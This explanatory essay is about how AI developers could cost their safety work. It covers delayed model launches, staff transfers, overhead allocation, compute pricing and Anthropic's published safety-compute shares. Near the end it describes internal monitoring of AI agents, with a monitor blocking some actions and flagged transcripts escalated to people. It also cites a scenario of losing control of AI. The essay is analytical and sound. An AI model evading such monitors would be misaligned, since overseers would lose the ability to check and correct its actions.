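Anthropic's latest delay applies to the start of pre-training. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the extra weeks to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, delaying some launches.

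Amodei called the six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to the Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the release may slip by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research is continuing and will offset part of the delay, as Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay cited in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

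Anthropic had already held back a finished model, Mythos. Amodei said the delay lasted four months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. He has also said that it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company.

OpenAI has paused both training and releases. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes a pause of a few weeks in OpenAI's biggest training run and calls the decision expensive but gives no figure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said on 18 November that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed GPT-6.1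 Astra because it needed more time to bring the model up to its internal safety standards.

It makes a big difference whether a company has delayed a model or shelved it. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $60m a week after the cost of serving customers, on top of what its existing models bring in, and releases it six weeks late. If the six weeks of income are gone for good, the loss is:

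*6 × $60m = $360m*

This calculation is right if the model has a fixed end date, for instance because a rival's better model will replace it next autumn regardless of the delay. A six-week delay then leaves 46 weeks of sales instead of 52.

If the end date moves back too, the developer still gets its 52 weeks of income, or $3.12bn, but gets it six weeks later. Money that arrives later is worth less, because the developer could have invested it in the meantime. With a discount rate of 10% a year, and treating the year's income as one sum for simplicity, the loss is:

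*$3.12bn − $3.12bn ÷ 1.10^(6/52) ≈ $34m*

The same six-week delay costs either $360m or $34m, depending on what customers and rivals do. Many real delays probably fall in between. If the model starts six weeks late but loses only three weeks of its selling life, the developer gives up $180m of income. It also receives the remaining $2.94bn late, which costs another $32m, for a total of about $212m.

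A developer that never releases a model may lose the whole $3.12bn, but a successor may win back many of the same customers, and the developer saves what it would have spent on the launch. A company estimating the cost of withholding GPT-6.1 Astra would have to decide how much of the lost income the next model will recover, and that decision could easily change the estimate by a factor of ten.

The argument for the higher figures is that leads in AI don't last. 80,000 Hours points out that every week a company holds back gives rivals time to release something better and attract the company's customers, investors and researchers. Customers who rebuild their software around a competitor's model may not come back, in which case even $360m is too low.

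Holding back a finished model may shrink a US company's lead over Chinese developers by less than the length of the delay, because it leaves them with less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US companies closely. ChinaTalk also doubts that the revenue US companies lost would necessarily go to Chinese ones. This doesn't help Anthropic against OpenAI or Google if they keep releasing models.

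Company-wide revenue is a poor basis for these estimates. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter at $16.8bn, or about $1.3bn a week, so six weeks of revenue would be nearly $8bn, but Anthropic's existing models kept selling during that time. Revenue per employee is also a poor basis. It is over $6.6m a year, which would value the work of 100 engineers at more than $660m a year, but most of that revenue depends on computing power and on models the company has already built.

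An estimate should also subtract the losses that the delay was expected to prevent. Suppose releasing the model on time carried a 5% chance of an incident that would cost the developer $2bn, and six weeks of extra work removed that risk. The delay then avoids an expected loss of $100m, and the estimate falls from $360m to $260m. The 5% would be little more than a guess, but leaving it out means assuming the risk was zero, which is odd if the company delayed the model for safety reasons.

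Outsiders also have trouble establishing that a delay happened at all. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pre-training starts. The objection is fair, and it applies to any company that announces the postponement of an internal project. But Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, before the essay, disclosed a recent decision to delay pre-training by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing doesn't establish whether the company would have been ready in November.

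### Counting the same engineers twice

Adding lost income to the fully loaded cost of the engineers whose move caused the delay counts their time twice. The fully loaded cost is the price of their time, and the lost income is the value of what they would have produced with it.

The engineer from the first example, who moves from pre-training to monitoring for six months, shows why. Her fully loaded cost for those six months is $0.6m. Suppose her pre-training work would have brought in $0.9m.

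| Six months of one engineer | Stays in pre-training | Moves to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of her time | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| Income from her work | $0.9m | $0 |
| Result for the company | +$0.3m | −$0.6m |

Her move leaves the company $0.9m worse off in total. Adding her $0.6m to get $1.5m would be a mistake, because the company would have had to spend that $0.6m to get the $0.9m. At the invented developer, the 100 redirected engineers have a fully loaded cost of $60m for the half-year. If their move caused a delay that lost $360m, the sum of the two, $420m, would be neither the marginal cost nor the fully loaded cost.

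Lost income can go alongside *marginal* cost, because the baseline contains neither the extra spending nor the loss. With $12m for staff, $30m for computing power and $360m of lost income, the decision would leave the developer $402m worse off. The $360m must include only the income still lost after the 20 replacements have done what they can to make up for the missing engineers. It should also have its own line because it depends on a sales forecast, whereas the $42m for staff and computing power comes from invoices and payslips once the baseline is settled.

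### The same decision a year later

Marginal cost is the best test of whether a decision changed what a company spends. If a developer promises $265m of new safety money but its spending rises by $42m, most of the money came from existing budgets.

Marginal cost is a poor guide to effort, however. A developer that hires 100 outsiders for safety work at the invented developer's rates will report $60m for the first half-year, but one that moves 100 of its own engineers to safety and replaces none of them will report zero. Constantin reports that the staff Anthropic is now moving include several of its most senior capabilities leads, and a marginal costing would not count the value of their experience.

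The measure gets harder to use over time. When the invented developer writes its budget on 1 January, the natural baseline is that everyone stays where they are. That baseline already includes the 100 engineers in safety work and the 20 replacements in their posts, so continuing the effort has a marginal cost of zero, even though the replacements will cost $20m that year. A developer could keep 220 people on safety for a decade and report new spending only in the first year.

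The new baseline also lets the developer claim credit twice. If it moves the engineers back in the second year and dismisses their replacements, its spending falls, but it has no reason to announce this. If it then repeats the original decision in the third year, it can report another $12m of new staff spending.

A developer can prevent this by keeping the original baseline until the end date it recorded in the last step of the procedure. Against that baseline, the replacements' $20m still appears in the second year, and the engineers' early return counts as a change to the plan. But a company that doubles in size within a year can do little more than guess what it would have done without a decision made three years ago. A baseline for a staff transfer is probably usable for about two years at most. After that, the number of people working on safety is a better record of whether the effort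 continued.

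## Calculating the fully loaded cost

In the year of its decision, the invented developer's safety staff have a fully loaded cost of $204m. The 120 people who already worked on safety cost $144m (120 × $1.2m), and the 100 engineers who joined them at mid-year cost $60m (100 × half a year × $1.2m). Neither figure needs a baseline. The preparer has to find out how much time went into safety and what that time cost:

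1. Measure the time that staff spent on safety.
2. Price it at full pay, including benefits and stock awards.
3. Gather the shared costs into one or more pools.
4. Choose an allocation base for each pool, such as staff hours or accelerator hours (hours of use of the chips that train and run models).
5. Divide the pool by the base to get a rate, and apply the rate to safety work.
6. Remove anything counted twice.

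The invented developer has one overhead pool of $400m a year and divides it by its 2,000 technical staff, which gives the $0.2m per person. Adding the 20 replacements to the base would lower that rate by only about 1%.

Organisations that receive US federal grants already do most of this. The rules they follow, known as the Uniform Guidance, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024). An AI company doesn't have to follow these rules when it describes its own spending, but they deal with the same problems and auditors know them.

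Anyone borrowing a clause should check which version applies. The White House budget office proposed sweeping changes in May 2026, but a law signed in September stops it from finalizing them through 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). The rules already differ between funders. The NIH, which funds medical research, still applies older overhead provisions to its awards.

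### Measuring the time

The easiest method is to count the people on the safety teams and treat all their time as safety work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates a headcount by team as fairly easy to produce, because personnel departments already keep the records.

The count can be too high or too low. If the 120 people on the invented developer's safety teams spent a tenth of their time helping to launch products, the $144m would be $14.4m too high. If the other 1,880 technical staff each spent 2% of their time on safety, the count would leave out the equivalent of 38 people, or about $45m. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that an outside estimate had left out this kind of embedded work.

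The date of the count matters too. A year-end headcount would include 220 people on safety and give a cost of $264m, which is $60m too high because 100 of them had worked on safety for only six months. (The $264m is close to the $265m for the whole decision only by coincidence.) Monthly counts remove most of this error.

Timesheets work better for people who divide their week. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compensation—personal services* requires a grant recipient's records to accurately reflect the work performed and to cover everything the employer pays the person to do, with a total of no more than 100%. An AI developer should especially copy the second requirement, because it stops one manager from reporting 60% of an engineer's time as safety while another reports 60% as product work. But people often fill in timesheets from memory, and their entries may be biased toward the answer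 their employer would like.

Software could record how researchers spend their time, so that they would not have to recall it. Chan and colleagues suggest a tool that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. They acknowledge that employees may object on privacy grounds and that the tool would miss time spent thinking away from the computer. It would probably also have trouble distinguishing safety work from capability work, since debugging a training run looks much the same in both.

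A sampled survey asks staff at random moments what they are doing. The federal rules let states, local governments and tribes use this method with approval, mainly for public assistance programmes such as Medicaid. The sample must be drawn from all the employees whose pay will be divided using the results, it must cover the whole period, and the results must be statistically valid. An AI company would fail the first condition if it surveyed only its safety teams, and the second if it surveyed only during the month after a big announcement.

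Sampling error is easy to calculate. The invented developer's safety staff did 170 person-years of work in the year (120 plus half of 100), which is 8.5% of the total. Suppose it collects 1,000 random answers and 85 of them are "safety". The 95% margin of error is:

*1.96 × √(0.085 × 0.915 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.7 percentage points*

For a staff bill of $2.4bn, that gives a range from about $163m to $245m. With 10,000 answers, or five from each person, the range narrows to between $191m and $217m. The true range is somewhat wider, because several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. A larger sample also does not correct for staff who describe ordinary work as safety.

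Code changes, experiment logs and planning documents show what a company worked on but are weak evidence of hours. An engineer can spend ten minutes starting an experiment that runs for a week, or a month on an idea that produces only two lines in a log. Project plans are even weaker evidence because they are written before the work. Under the federal rules, such estimates are not sufficient support for a charge, though an organisation can use them provisionally and correct them later. It can also ignore changes of a month or two in how staff divide their time, if the division is reasonable over a longer period. A developer could therefore leave out an engineer's fortnight on a product launch, but not a three-month transfer.

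For most developers, monthly team counts corrected by a random survey would probably be good enough. Even the federal rules don't require a precise assessment from universities, because teaching, research and administration are so mixed together. Whichever method the company uses, it is more honest to publish the result as "about $200m" than as "$204.0m".

None of these methods counts safety research done by AI agents, whose cost appears under computing power. Chan and colleagues treat a falling number of researchers as one possible sign of automation. A drop in safety staff costs might therefore mean that the company is doing less safety work or that it has given more of the work to AI agents.

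### Pricing the time, including stock

The federal definition of compensation covers "all remuneration, paid currently or accrued". For AI researchers, that has to include stock awards, which can be a large part of their pay. Stock awards use no cash, but leaving them out would understate the cost of safety work. Engineers accept lower salaries because they also receive shares, and existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

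Under US accounting rules, a company generally values shares granted to an employee at their price on the grant date, then spreads that value over the period the employee must work to earn them. Suppose the invented developer pays an engineer $0.4m a year in salary and benefits, and grants her 24,000 shares at $100 each, which she earns over four years. The grant is worth $2.4m, so it adds $0.6m a year and brings her annual pay to $1.0m. The recorded cost of the shares stays at $0.6m a year even if the share price later doubles or halves.

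A colleague who gets the same number of shares a year later, when the price is $300, has a recorded stock cost of $1.8m a year and total pay of $2.2m. If all 100 redirected engineers had his terms, their half-year would cost $120m instead of $60m for the same work. The gap will be smaller at companies that fix the dollar value of a grant rather than the number of shares.

A developer can reduce the problem by costing each employee at the company's average pay for their grade. Safety spending then doesn't depend on whether the people who moved joined before or after the share price rose. Grade averages preserve differences in seniority, which a company-wide average would hide. Publishing the stock portion separately also helps, because readers can't otherwise tell a rise in safety work from a rise in the share price.

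The grant-day value of the share awards is the better choice for a published figure. Repricing them at today's share price would be closer to what the engineers think they earn, but the total would change from week to week with the stock market and would no longer match the audited accounts.

A recent stock market listing distorts costs in a different way. Private companies often grant shares that employees receive only if the company lists or is sold. Companies usually record no cost for those shares until the listing, when they can record several years' worth at once. If Anthropic's awards had such a condition, its first accounts as a listed company would greatly overstate the cost of a year of an engineer's time. Anyone estimating safety spending should spread the amount over the years in which employees did the work, and explain the difference from the accounts.

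### Dividing the overhead

A *direct* cost is one that a company can assign to a single activity fairly easily and accurately, such as the pay of someone who only tests models. Overhead consists of *indirect* costs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cost Principles* state that there is no universal rule for classifying costs as direct or indirect, but they normally treat administrative and clerical salaries as indirect. Cybersecurity can be a direct cost if it relates to one specific award, so an AI company could reasonably charge the cost of guarding a restricted computing cluster directly to security and count its ordinary network security as overhead.

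The US accounting standard for research and development, ASC 730, also includes overhead. As excerpted in KPMG's *Research and development* (2025), it counts a reasonable allocation of indirect costs, but not general administration that has no clear connection to research. It gives no formula for the allocation. For the research tax credit, the IRS's *Revised ASC 730 Directive* starts from the same costs and subtracts several kinds, including general and administrative costs, so one company can have two legitimate research totals with different amounts of overhead.

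The hypothetical developer's $400m is part of its $10bn research and development expense, so any overhead it includes should be connected with research, which rules out a share of the sales department's rent.

Next, the company has to choose an allocation base. The federal standard is to assign costs to each activity in proportion to the benefit it receives, but that leaves the company a lot of discretion. Safety work took up 8.5% of the invented developer's staff time over the year but only 5.5% of its research compute (3% all year, plus another 5% for half the year). The table divides the same $400m in three ways.

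| How the developer divides the $400m | 120 existing safety staff | 100 redirected engineers | Total overhead on safety | Total staff cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By headcount | $24m | $10m | $34m | $204m |
| By research compute | $12m | $10m | $22m | $192m |
| $300m by headcount, $100m by research compute | $21m | $10m | $31m | $201m |

Allocating overhead by compute instead of headcount cuts the overhead on safety by more than a third but the total staff cost by only 6%, because pay makes up most of the total. The redirected engineers' $60m stays the same only because they happen to be 5% of the staff and to take 5% of the compute with them. If they had taken only 1%, their overhead by compute would have been $2m. Including the extra capacity that the developer rented, which the table leaves out, would raise the $22m to $23.6m.

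The choice between dividing overhead by headcount and by compute matters much more for a single team. A team of ten that uses 2% of the compute all year would bear $2m of overhead under the headcount method and $8m under the compute method.

The third row is the most defensible. It uses a separate base for each kind of cost, charging offices and management by headcount and the engineers who support the computing clusters by compute. Large universities and nonprofits make a similar split under the federal rules, which separate indirect costs into facilities and administration. Dividing overhead in proportion to pay, which is also common, suits AI companies badly because a researcher with $3m of stock doesn't need more office space than one with $0.5m.

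The choice of which costs to include in the pool can matter more than the choice of base. The invented developer has another $0.6bn of "other" research expense, which is left out of the $204m on the assumption that it belongs to particular projects outside safety. If the developer treated all of it as overhead and allocated it by headcount, this would add $51m to safety's staff cost, raising it by a quarter to $255m.

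Small organisations can avoid most of this with a flat rate. According to JRCPA's *Uniform Guidance* (2026), nonprofits without a negotiated federal rate can charge up to 15% of a modified total of their direct costs; the limit was 10% before the 2024 revision. Adding 15% to pay at the invented developer would give $57.5m for the 100 engineers instead of $60m. A disclosed flat rate is a sensible start for a company that has never calculated its overhead.

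### Removing double counting

The most common way to count a cost twice is to charge it directly while leaving similar costs in the pool. Suppose the safety teams have their own recruiter and the developer charges her cost to safety, while every other recruiter is in the pool. The developer is then charging safety for its own recruiter and a share of everybody else's. The federal rules for grants forbid this, and *Direct costs*, part of the rules for government contracts, does too. To avoid it, the developer can put all its recruiters in the pool or charge every team for its own.

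Managers' pay can be counted twice too. If the head of a safety team is one of the 120, the $400m can't also include her pay as management. It can't include the pay of engineers who keep the clusters running either, if the developer's price for an hour of computing already covers it.

It's just as easy to leave a cost out of both places. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that the research computing figure from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, covers fees paid to outside providers but not the hardware the company owns.

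The $12m for the 20 replacement hires stays out of the total, because it is a marginal cost and pays for no safety work.

### NASA's attempt

Calculating the fully loaded cost can be hard in a large organisation. NASA began moving to full cost accounting in 1995 and planned to have the system running in 2001. A project's cost would then include purchases from contractors, the pay of the civil servants who worked on it and a share of the agency's facilities. The civil servants were on the payroll anyway, like engineers whom an AI developer moves to safety work.

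In June 2003 NASA announced that the main part of its new accounting system was fully operational at all ten of its centres. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the system still lacked about two-thirds of the transaction types NASA needed and did not yet support full cost accounting. GAO's *Lack of Disciplined Cost-Estimating Processes Hinders Effective Program Management* (2004) reported that NASA still could not collect, maintain and report the full cost of its programmes. GAO's *Long-standing Financial Management Challenges Threaten NASA's Ability to Manage Its Programs* (2005) found that the new system had not solved the problem of producing credible cost estimates.

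The GAO blamed poor preparation and the way NASA bought and introduced the system, not the idea of full costing. An AI developer has an easier job, since it can calculate the full cost of one activity involving a few hundred people before it attempts the rest. But it should build the records before it announces a full cost.

### Objections to the method

The fully loaded cost measures what an activity uses, without requiring anyone to guess the baseline. For the redirected engineers, the marginal staff cost ranges from −$12m to $28m across the five baselines, but the fully loaded cost is $60m under all of them. The fully loaded cost for a full second year would be $120m.

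A company could make its safety spending look bigger by charging too much overhead to it. If the invented developer charged its safety staff double the normal rate, their overhead would rise from $34m to $68m with no extra work. The remedy is for the company to publish how it divides the whole overhead pool. The overhead charged to all activities has to add up to $400m, so the other teams' rate would fall from $0.2m a person to about $0.18m, and readers could see the difference. Federal grant recipients likewise have to charge a share of overhead to every activity that benefits from it, including activities the government won't pay for.

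Requiring a senior executive's signature also helps. A vice president, chief financial officer or someone more senior must certify a grant recipient's overhead proposal. Without a certified proposal, the government can refuse to pay any overhead or set the rate itself. Nobody has that power over a voluntary safety figure, so readers have to rely more on the published division of the pool.

Shared costs have no uniquely correct division, and better accounting won't change that. An office lease, for example, has no part that is specifically for safety. The federal rules accept this and let an organisation use "any reasonable documented basis" when the work is too interrelated to work out each project's share. Readers need the company to name its basis, keep it from year to year, and recalculate earlier years if it changes. If the invented developer shows pay and overhead separately, a reader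 who distrusts overhead altogether can exclude it and still have the $170m figure for pay.

Another complaint is that full costing makes a transfer look like new money. In a press release, a developer could easily call the rise in safety staff costs from $144m to $204m a $60m investment. To avoid that, it should say that the $60m paid for people who moved from other research, and that the other research lost 50 engineer-years of work and got 10 back from the replacements.

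## Putting a price on redirected computing power

Computing power accounts for $205m of the invented developer's $265m total, more than three times as much as the engineers. Of that $205m, $30m is for new rentals, for which the developer has an invoice. The other $175m is the price assigned to machines it was already paying for, and other defensible prices for them range from about zero to $245m.

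Developers get computing power in three ways. They can buy accelerators and pay most of the cost up front. They can sign a contract for several years with a cloud company and owe the money whether or not they use the machines. Or they can rent machines for hours or weeks, usually at a higher price, and stop paying when they return them. Moving machines from one team to another doesn't change these bills unless the safety team keeps short-term rentals that the old team was about to return. In that case, the rent from then on is an extra cost.

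Gan, citing Anthropic's filing, reports that the company buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments, well before the machines come into use. Under such commitments, a July decision to redirect machines can do little to change that year's computing bill, though it may enlarge the next order. If the invented developer signs a bigger contract in December to make up for the redirected machines, the extra spending is the computing equivalent of replacement hiring and belongs in the marginal cost of later years. Growth will make that extra spending hard to spot. By Gan's account, Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and with orders growing that fast, a few extra percent could easily go unnoticed unless somebody wrote down the reason.

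### What an hour costs

Suppose the invented developer has 500,000 accelerators for research, at an average cost of $14,000 a year each. For one that it owns, that could be a purchase price of $50,000, including a share of the building and the network, spread over five years, plus $4,000 a year for electricity and upkeep. The total is the $7bn in its accounts. If each accelerator is in use 80% of the time, or about 7,000 hours a year, the developer gets 3.5 billion hours of work at $2.00 each. The cost of redirecting 5% of them for half a year is:

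*3.5 billion × 5% × ½ = 87.5 million hours*

*87.5 million × $2.00 = $175m*

The $2.00 rate spreads the cost of idle time over all the work the machines do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for how AI companies could publish their use of computing power, lists idle machines separately. That category covers spares, breakdowns and new equipment that hasn't started work. With that method, the invented developer's rate would be $1.60 an hour, safety would be charged $140m, and $1.4bn a year would be listed as idle. Either method is fine if the developer applies it to all its teams.

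An average also hides differences between chips. A developer that gives its safety teams old accelerators costing $1.20 an hour, and keeps the new ones for training, has spent $105m on the 87.5 million hours, not $175m. Dean and Larsen suggest converting all chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of Nvidia's H100, before adding up the hours. That gives a fairer measure of how much computing the safety teams got, but the developer should calculate the cost using the rate for the chips they actually used.

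### Four prices for the same hours

| Price | Per hour | The redirected 87.5 million hours | With the $30m of rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cash cost | about $0 | about $0 | $30m |
| Average contract cost | $2.00 | $175m | $205m |
| Market rental price | $2.80 | $245m | $275m |
| Value in the use given up | $0.47 | $41m | $71m |

The bottom row depends on a sales forecast and a guess about how research responds to computing power, both of which come up below.

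The added cash cost belongs in a marginal costing, which is why the $42m includes only the $30m of rentals for computing.

Average contract cost is the right price for a fully loaded figure because, if the developer prices every team's hours at $2.00, the teams' costs add up to the $7bn in its accounts. A reader can then check that safety was priced the same way as other work. Adding the engineers' $60m to the $205m for computing gives the fully loaded figure of $265m.

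The market rental price is what the developer would pay, or could charge, for the same machines today. If that is 40% above its contract price, the redirected hours are worth $245m. This is the right price if the developer would otherwise have rented the machines out, because it gave up that income. It also suits comparing developers that signed their contracts at different times. If one pays $2.00 an hour and the other $2.80 for identical chips, using contract cost makes the second look 40% more generous for the same work. And if a developer lends computing power to outside researchers, the market price is what they would otherwise have had to pay.

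The $245m is based on the market price, which the developer did not pay. If it divides that figure by the $3.5bn its research computing cost for the half-year, it will report a share of 7%, although it redirected only 5% of that computing. It also might not have been able to sell all 87.5 million hours at $2.80, since that is roughly 20,000 accelerators running day and night for six months. Market prices can also fall. At $1.50 an hour, the redirected computing would be worth $131m, and a developer that had quoted the market price when it was high would be tempted to go back to contract cost.

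### When machines would have stood idle

Idle machines cost almost as much as busy ones, because the main saving is electricity. If the redirected accelerators would otherwise have sat idle, and the extra power costs $0.10 an hour for each one, the added cash cost is just under $9m and the value of the use given up is zero. The fully loaded figure should still include the $175m contract cost, because safety work used the machines. But the developer can't call that $175m a sacrifice, since it would have paid for the contract anyway.

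This is probably uncommon at the leading companies. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its filing that demand for computing power has historically exceeded its supply. The company also warns that it could end up with leased or dedicated equipment that doesn't suit its needs. Such equipment might be cheap to give to a safety team even during a general shortage.

OpenAI has published some evidence of where computing power goes when a safety measure frees it. On 7 August it moved Astra, then unreleased, into more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures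 imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the comparison, and that the total fell by about 2%.

The restriction cost OpenAI the difference in value between what Astra's machines would have done and what they did instead. We can't tell from the allocation figures whether that difference was large or small. But the figures suggest that a developer should have to produce its usage logs if it claims its redirected machines would have stood idle for half a year.

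### What the machines would have produced

Estimating the value of the use given up requires some idea of what computing power produces, which Gan's model provides. In the model, a developer initially devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can do a programmer's job to one that outperforms the top human experts.

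Capability research and safety research both have diminishing returns in the model. Halving capability research's share of the computing power cuts the pace of progress only to 71% of what it was (1 ÷ √2). Because the stock of machines doubles every six months, the developer recovers some of the lost progress and finishes only 4.1 months late. Doubling safety research's share from 5% to 10% would double the contract cost but raise the rate of learning by about a fifth, partly because Gan assumes that half the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing power.

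The same square-root rule gives a rough figure for the invented developer, whose other research falls from 97% to 92% of its research compute:

*√(92 ÷ 97) ≈ 0.974*

Research runs 2.6% slower for 26 weeks, which puts it about five days behind. The earlier example of a delayed release assumed that a new model would earn $60m a week. At that rate, the delay costs $41m, or $0.47 for each redirected hour, if the income is never recovered, and about $4m if it only arrives later. Neither figure includes the effect of moving the engineers.

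A result so far below $175m should make the preparer suspicious. A developer that pays $2.00 for an hour of computing presumably expects even its least valuable hour to earn about that much. Either the developer has bought too many machines or the estimate omits something, most likely what the research would have contributed to later models. The square root is also an assumption. If progress slowed in direct proportion to the computing power, the loss would be $80m.

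Gan's model measures the effect of safety computing by the services customers lose rather than by prices, using an index that is not meant to represent revenue. It assumes diminishing returns, with the last unit of computing power customers receive worth half as much as the average unit. In the allocation that Gan uses to compare the options, safety's share has already risen to about 15% and customers have 35.2% of the machines. They receive services worth 27.7 index units over the 18 months, or an average of 0.79 for each percentage point of computing power. Taking away one more point would reduce those services by 0.39 units, half the average. On these assumptions, a developer that priced machines taken from customers at its average revenue per hour would overstate the loss by a factor of two.

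Taking the point from capability research instead delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, so customers wait longer for better models. If all the machines that capability research no longer needs after that can serve customers, customers also wait longer for those machines, and the cost is 0.66 units. If none of the machines can serve customers, the cost is 0.37 units.

These can be turned into money by supposing that customers would have received services worth $10bn over the 18 months in the starting allocation. One more point of computing power for safety then costs:

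| Where the computing power comes from | Cost of one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Customers | $126m |
| Capability research, if its machines can later serve customers | $211m |
| Capability research, if they can't | $118m |

The conversion uses the index loosely, but it shows that identical machines can have different prices depending on where they came from. Gan also compares the effect on risk. A point taken from capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 25% more than one taken from customers, because slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. Allowing for that, customers are the cheaper source if they would have more than 63.5% of the computing power once capability research is finished, and capability research is cheaper if they would have less.

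These numbers are too tentative to rely on. Gan takes the central risk estimate, a 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as a scenario. The model covers a single developer and represents its rivals only by a 12-month limit on delay. The starting shares are also assumptions. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers makes up no more than 27% to 38% of the company's spending on computing power. At 27%, capability research is the cheaper source of computing power, even if customers could use every machine it freed.

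### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Outsiders seldom see what a developer pays for an hour of computing. They more often see percentages, which can be very ambiguous. "We have moved 5% of our computing power to safety" describes the invented developer's decision if the 5% refers to research compute, and the amount is then $175m over half a year. If the developer also spent $5bn a year on computing for customers and the 5% referred to all its computing, the amount would be $300m. If safety's own computing power had grown by 5%, from 3% of research compute to 3.15%, it would be about $5m. Readers also can't tell from the sentence whether the machines came from research or from customers, when the move began, or whether it is permanent.

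Anthropic published a more carefully defined figure on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposes that AI companies track how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. In a sample week, 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went into AI research and development.

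Anthropic's safety category included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni adds in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason.

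Anthropic's rule could substantially lower a developer's reported safety share. Suppose another developer also reports 6%, and training that serves both purposes equally uses a further 18% of its research compute. The rule counts none of that 18% as safety. In the earlier example of a $60m training project, the safety requirements accounted for $10m, a sixth of the total. Counting a sixth of the 18% would raise the developer's safety share from 6% to 9%.

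Anthropic also cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people than on machines, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. The company expects its numbers to shift if AI developers agree to slow down together, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor those numbers.

A week is a short sample, because large training runs occupy many machines for weeks and then stop. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of research compute, and a training run using 40 units ends and its machines go to customers, safety's share rises to 10% without any extra safety work. The sample also came four months before Anthropic announced its November transfer, so it can serve only as a baseline for judging that move.

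Press accounts disagree about the second figure, 12%. Soni reports that safety's share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Infobae, Business Today and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* give the same account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety spending. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

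Soni's reading is very likely right. Ghaffary's range fits it, although "monitoring" is an odd word for alignment and interpretability research. No other source shares EconoTimes's reading, and its article appeared more than five weeks after the others.

If Soni is right, nobody should add the 12% to the 6%, because the 6% already includes safety work done by AI. The two figures also limit how much of the research AI could have been driving. It can't have been more than half, measured by computing power, since 12% of anything larger would be more than the whole 6%. If it was a quarter, the remaining research devoted 4% of its computing power to safety:

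*25% × 12% + 75% × 4% = 6%*

Safety's share of the AI-driven total may be higher because people still run the biggest training runs, which would leave fewer of the machines used for capability work in that total. The higher share doesn't have to mean that Anthropic prefers to give safety work to AI.

Some proposals draw the line even more strictly than Anthropic did. Dean and Larsen count any computing power that improves capabilities at all as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather label harmless work as capability work than miss something that speeds up AI. That makes sense because they want to limit capability research at companies that may try to disguise it.

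This method works less well for costing safety, because what remains after removing all capability work isn't necessarily safety work. Westover and Sheffield's remainder can include narrow product development. They also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. That is reasonable when the aim is to slow AI down, but a team of 30 researchers who mostly read transcripts uses little computing power and still costs the invented developer $36m a year.

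### Monitoring models in use

Monitoring an AI agent usually means running another model to check what it does. When the agent works for customers, the monitor, like a misuse filter, is probably part of the cost of serving them. The invented developer's $7bn and $205m exclude that cost. In Dean and Larsen's made-up example disclosure, the classifiers that check for misuse use 4% of all computing power, as much as all the research that doesn't improve capabilities. At such a company, a safety total limited to research would miss at least half of the computing power used for protection.

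Developers also monitor the agents they use internally. Mint reports that in August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a person.

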